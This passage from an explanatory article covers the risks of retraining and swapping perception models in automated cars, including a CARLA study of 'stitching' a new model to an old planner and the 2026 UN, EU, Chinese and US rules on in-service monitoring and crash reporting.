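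Both filters carry a risk for a car fleet. Mirza and colleagues tested on sharp images, so their experiment doesn't show whether blurred training images would help a car whose camera has become hazy. Selecting images that suit the old model could remove the unfamiliar ones that prompted the retraining, such as e-scooter riders in the dark. Checking the labels and calibration of unusual recordings would be safer than discarding them.

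The retrained model then needs a test with new encounters, and it has to stay accurate on everything the old model did well. Recorded drives are not enough for this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model for the van with local recordings. It improved in the offline comparison but failed the check in which it controlled the vehicle, so they withheld it. The original model had passed in four of five trips. After such a check, a manufacturer can release the update to a small part of the fleet and compare alarm rates before updating the rest.

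### When a new perception model upsets the planner

An updated perception model can be more accurate than the old one and still make the car drive worse, because the planner has adapted to the old model's output. The risk is greatest in end-to-end systems where the planner receives the network's internal numbers, called a latent representation, instead of a list of objects. Two networks trained for the same task may encode the same information differently, so a number that signals an oncoming car in one might signal a kerb in the other.

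Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, used the CARLA simulator to measure the effect of replacing a driving system's perception model while leaving its planner unchanged. They then tried two remedies: retraining the planner, and "stitching", which places a small conversion layer between the new perception model and the old planner. The table gives the driving scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The original system scored 98.6.

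| Change to the perception model | Old planner, no repair | Planner retrained | Linear conversion | Convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting values | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different number and positions of cameras | 15.3 | 97.6 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Trained on nuScenes instead of simulated images | 34.8 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

In the first row, the developers retrained the model from different random starting values and kept the design, training data and sensors the same. The new model was almost as accurate as the old one at marking roads and objects on an overhead map, with an overlap of 0.586 against 0.593, but the driving score fell by nearly two thirds. The model for the new cameras had an overlap of 0.601, slightly higher than the old model's, and the driving score fell even further.

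Stitching was much faster than retraining. For the new cameras, the convolutional layer took 0.9 hours to train, compared with 22 hours for the planner. The linear conversion took about a minute but recovered only a third of the loss. Li and colleagues calculated the conversion from 2,048 pairs of internal representations, with each pair showing how the two perception models represented the same scene. To collect such pairs on real roads, a manufacturer would have to mount both camera sets on one car.

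The comparison in the last row is somewhat unfair to the retrained planner. The perception model trained on nuScenes performed poorly on simulated images, with an overlap of 0.178. The retrained planner received that poor output, while the convolutional layer was trained on labelled simulator images and improved the output before it reached the planner.

All the driving tests used one manoeuvre, a right turn without traffic lights into dense traffic, on routes of about 300 m. Even there, the car with new cameras was still seven points below the original score when it used the convolutional layer. Stitching may shorten adaptation, but the complete system still needs a new driving test.

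A planner that receives an ordinary object list is less exposed to a change of perception model, since "pedestrian, 20 m" means the same whichever network produced it. The planner may still depend on the old model's errors. If the old model placed pedestrians 1 m too close and engineers chose the braking point accordingly, a more accurate model will make the car stop 1 m closer to them.

### What the law requires after release

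UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements, and the texts differ in legal status.

One is a Global Technical Regulation, which the forum has adopted. It requires manufacturers to monitor and report performance in service and to fit a data storage system, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency, explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start incorporating the text into national law, and has to give its reasons if it decides it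 can't.

The other text is draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It was still pending in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on July 30, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits data mismatch, which can develop after any test. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft Global Technical Regulation: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events,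 and periodic reports on wider trends. A slow rise in missed e-scooter riders would fit best in the periodic reports.

Repairs that don't follow the manufacturer's instructions may also become reportable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to list them as an example of a maintenance issue. Replacing a windscreen without the prescribed camera calibration would be one such repair. Both UN texts apply to automated driving systems, so they don't cover a car with only driver assistance, even if it uses the same camera and perception model.

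The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on July 30, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes a standing order that currently requires named manufacturers and operators in the United States to report certain crashes, including some with driver assistance. They have five days to report a crash if the driver assistance or automated driving system was active within 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, the five-day rule also covers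 crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent rule.

Consumer Reports wants these reports to include the distance driven with the system active, because a crash rate can't be calculated from the number of crashes alone. It also wants companies to state whether the car was outside its ODD, which would help identify mismatches. NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is and not to require reports of near misses, because those reports would increase the burden on companies. A car that regularly overestimates the distance to pedestrians but hasn't yet hit anyone therefore produces no crash report. The manufacturer still has a separate duty to report safety defects, but it has to find the defect first.
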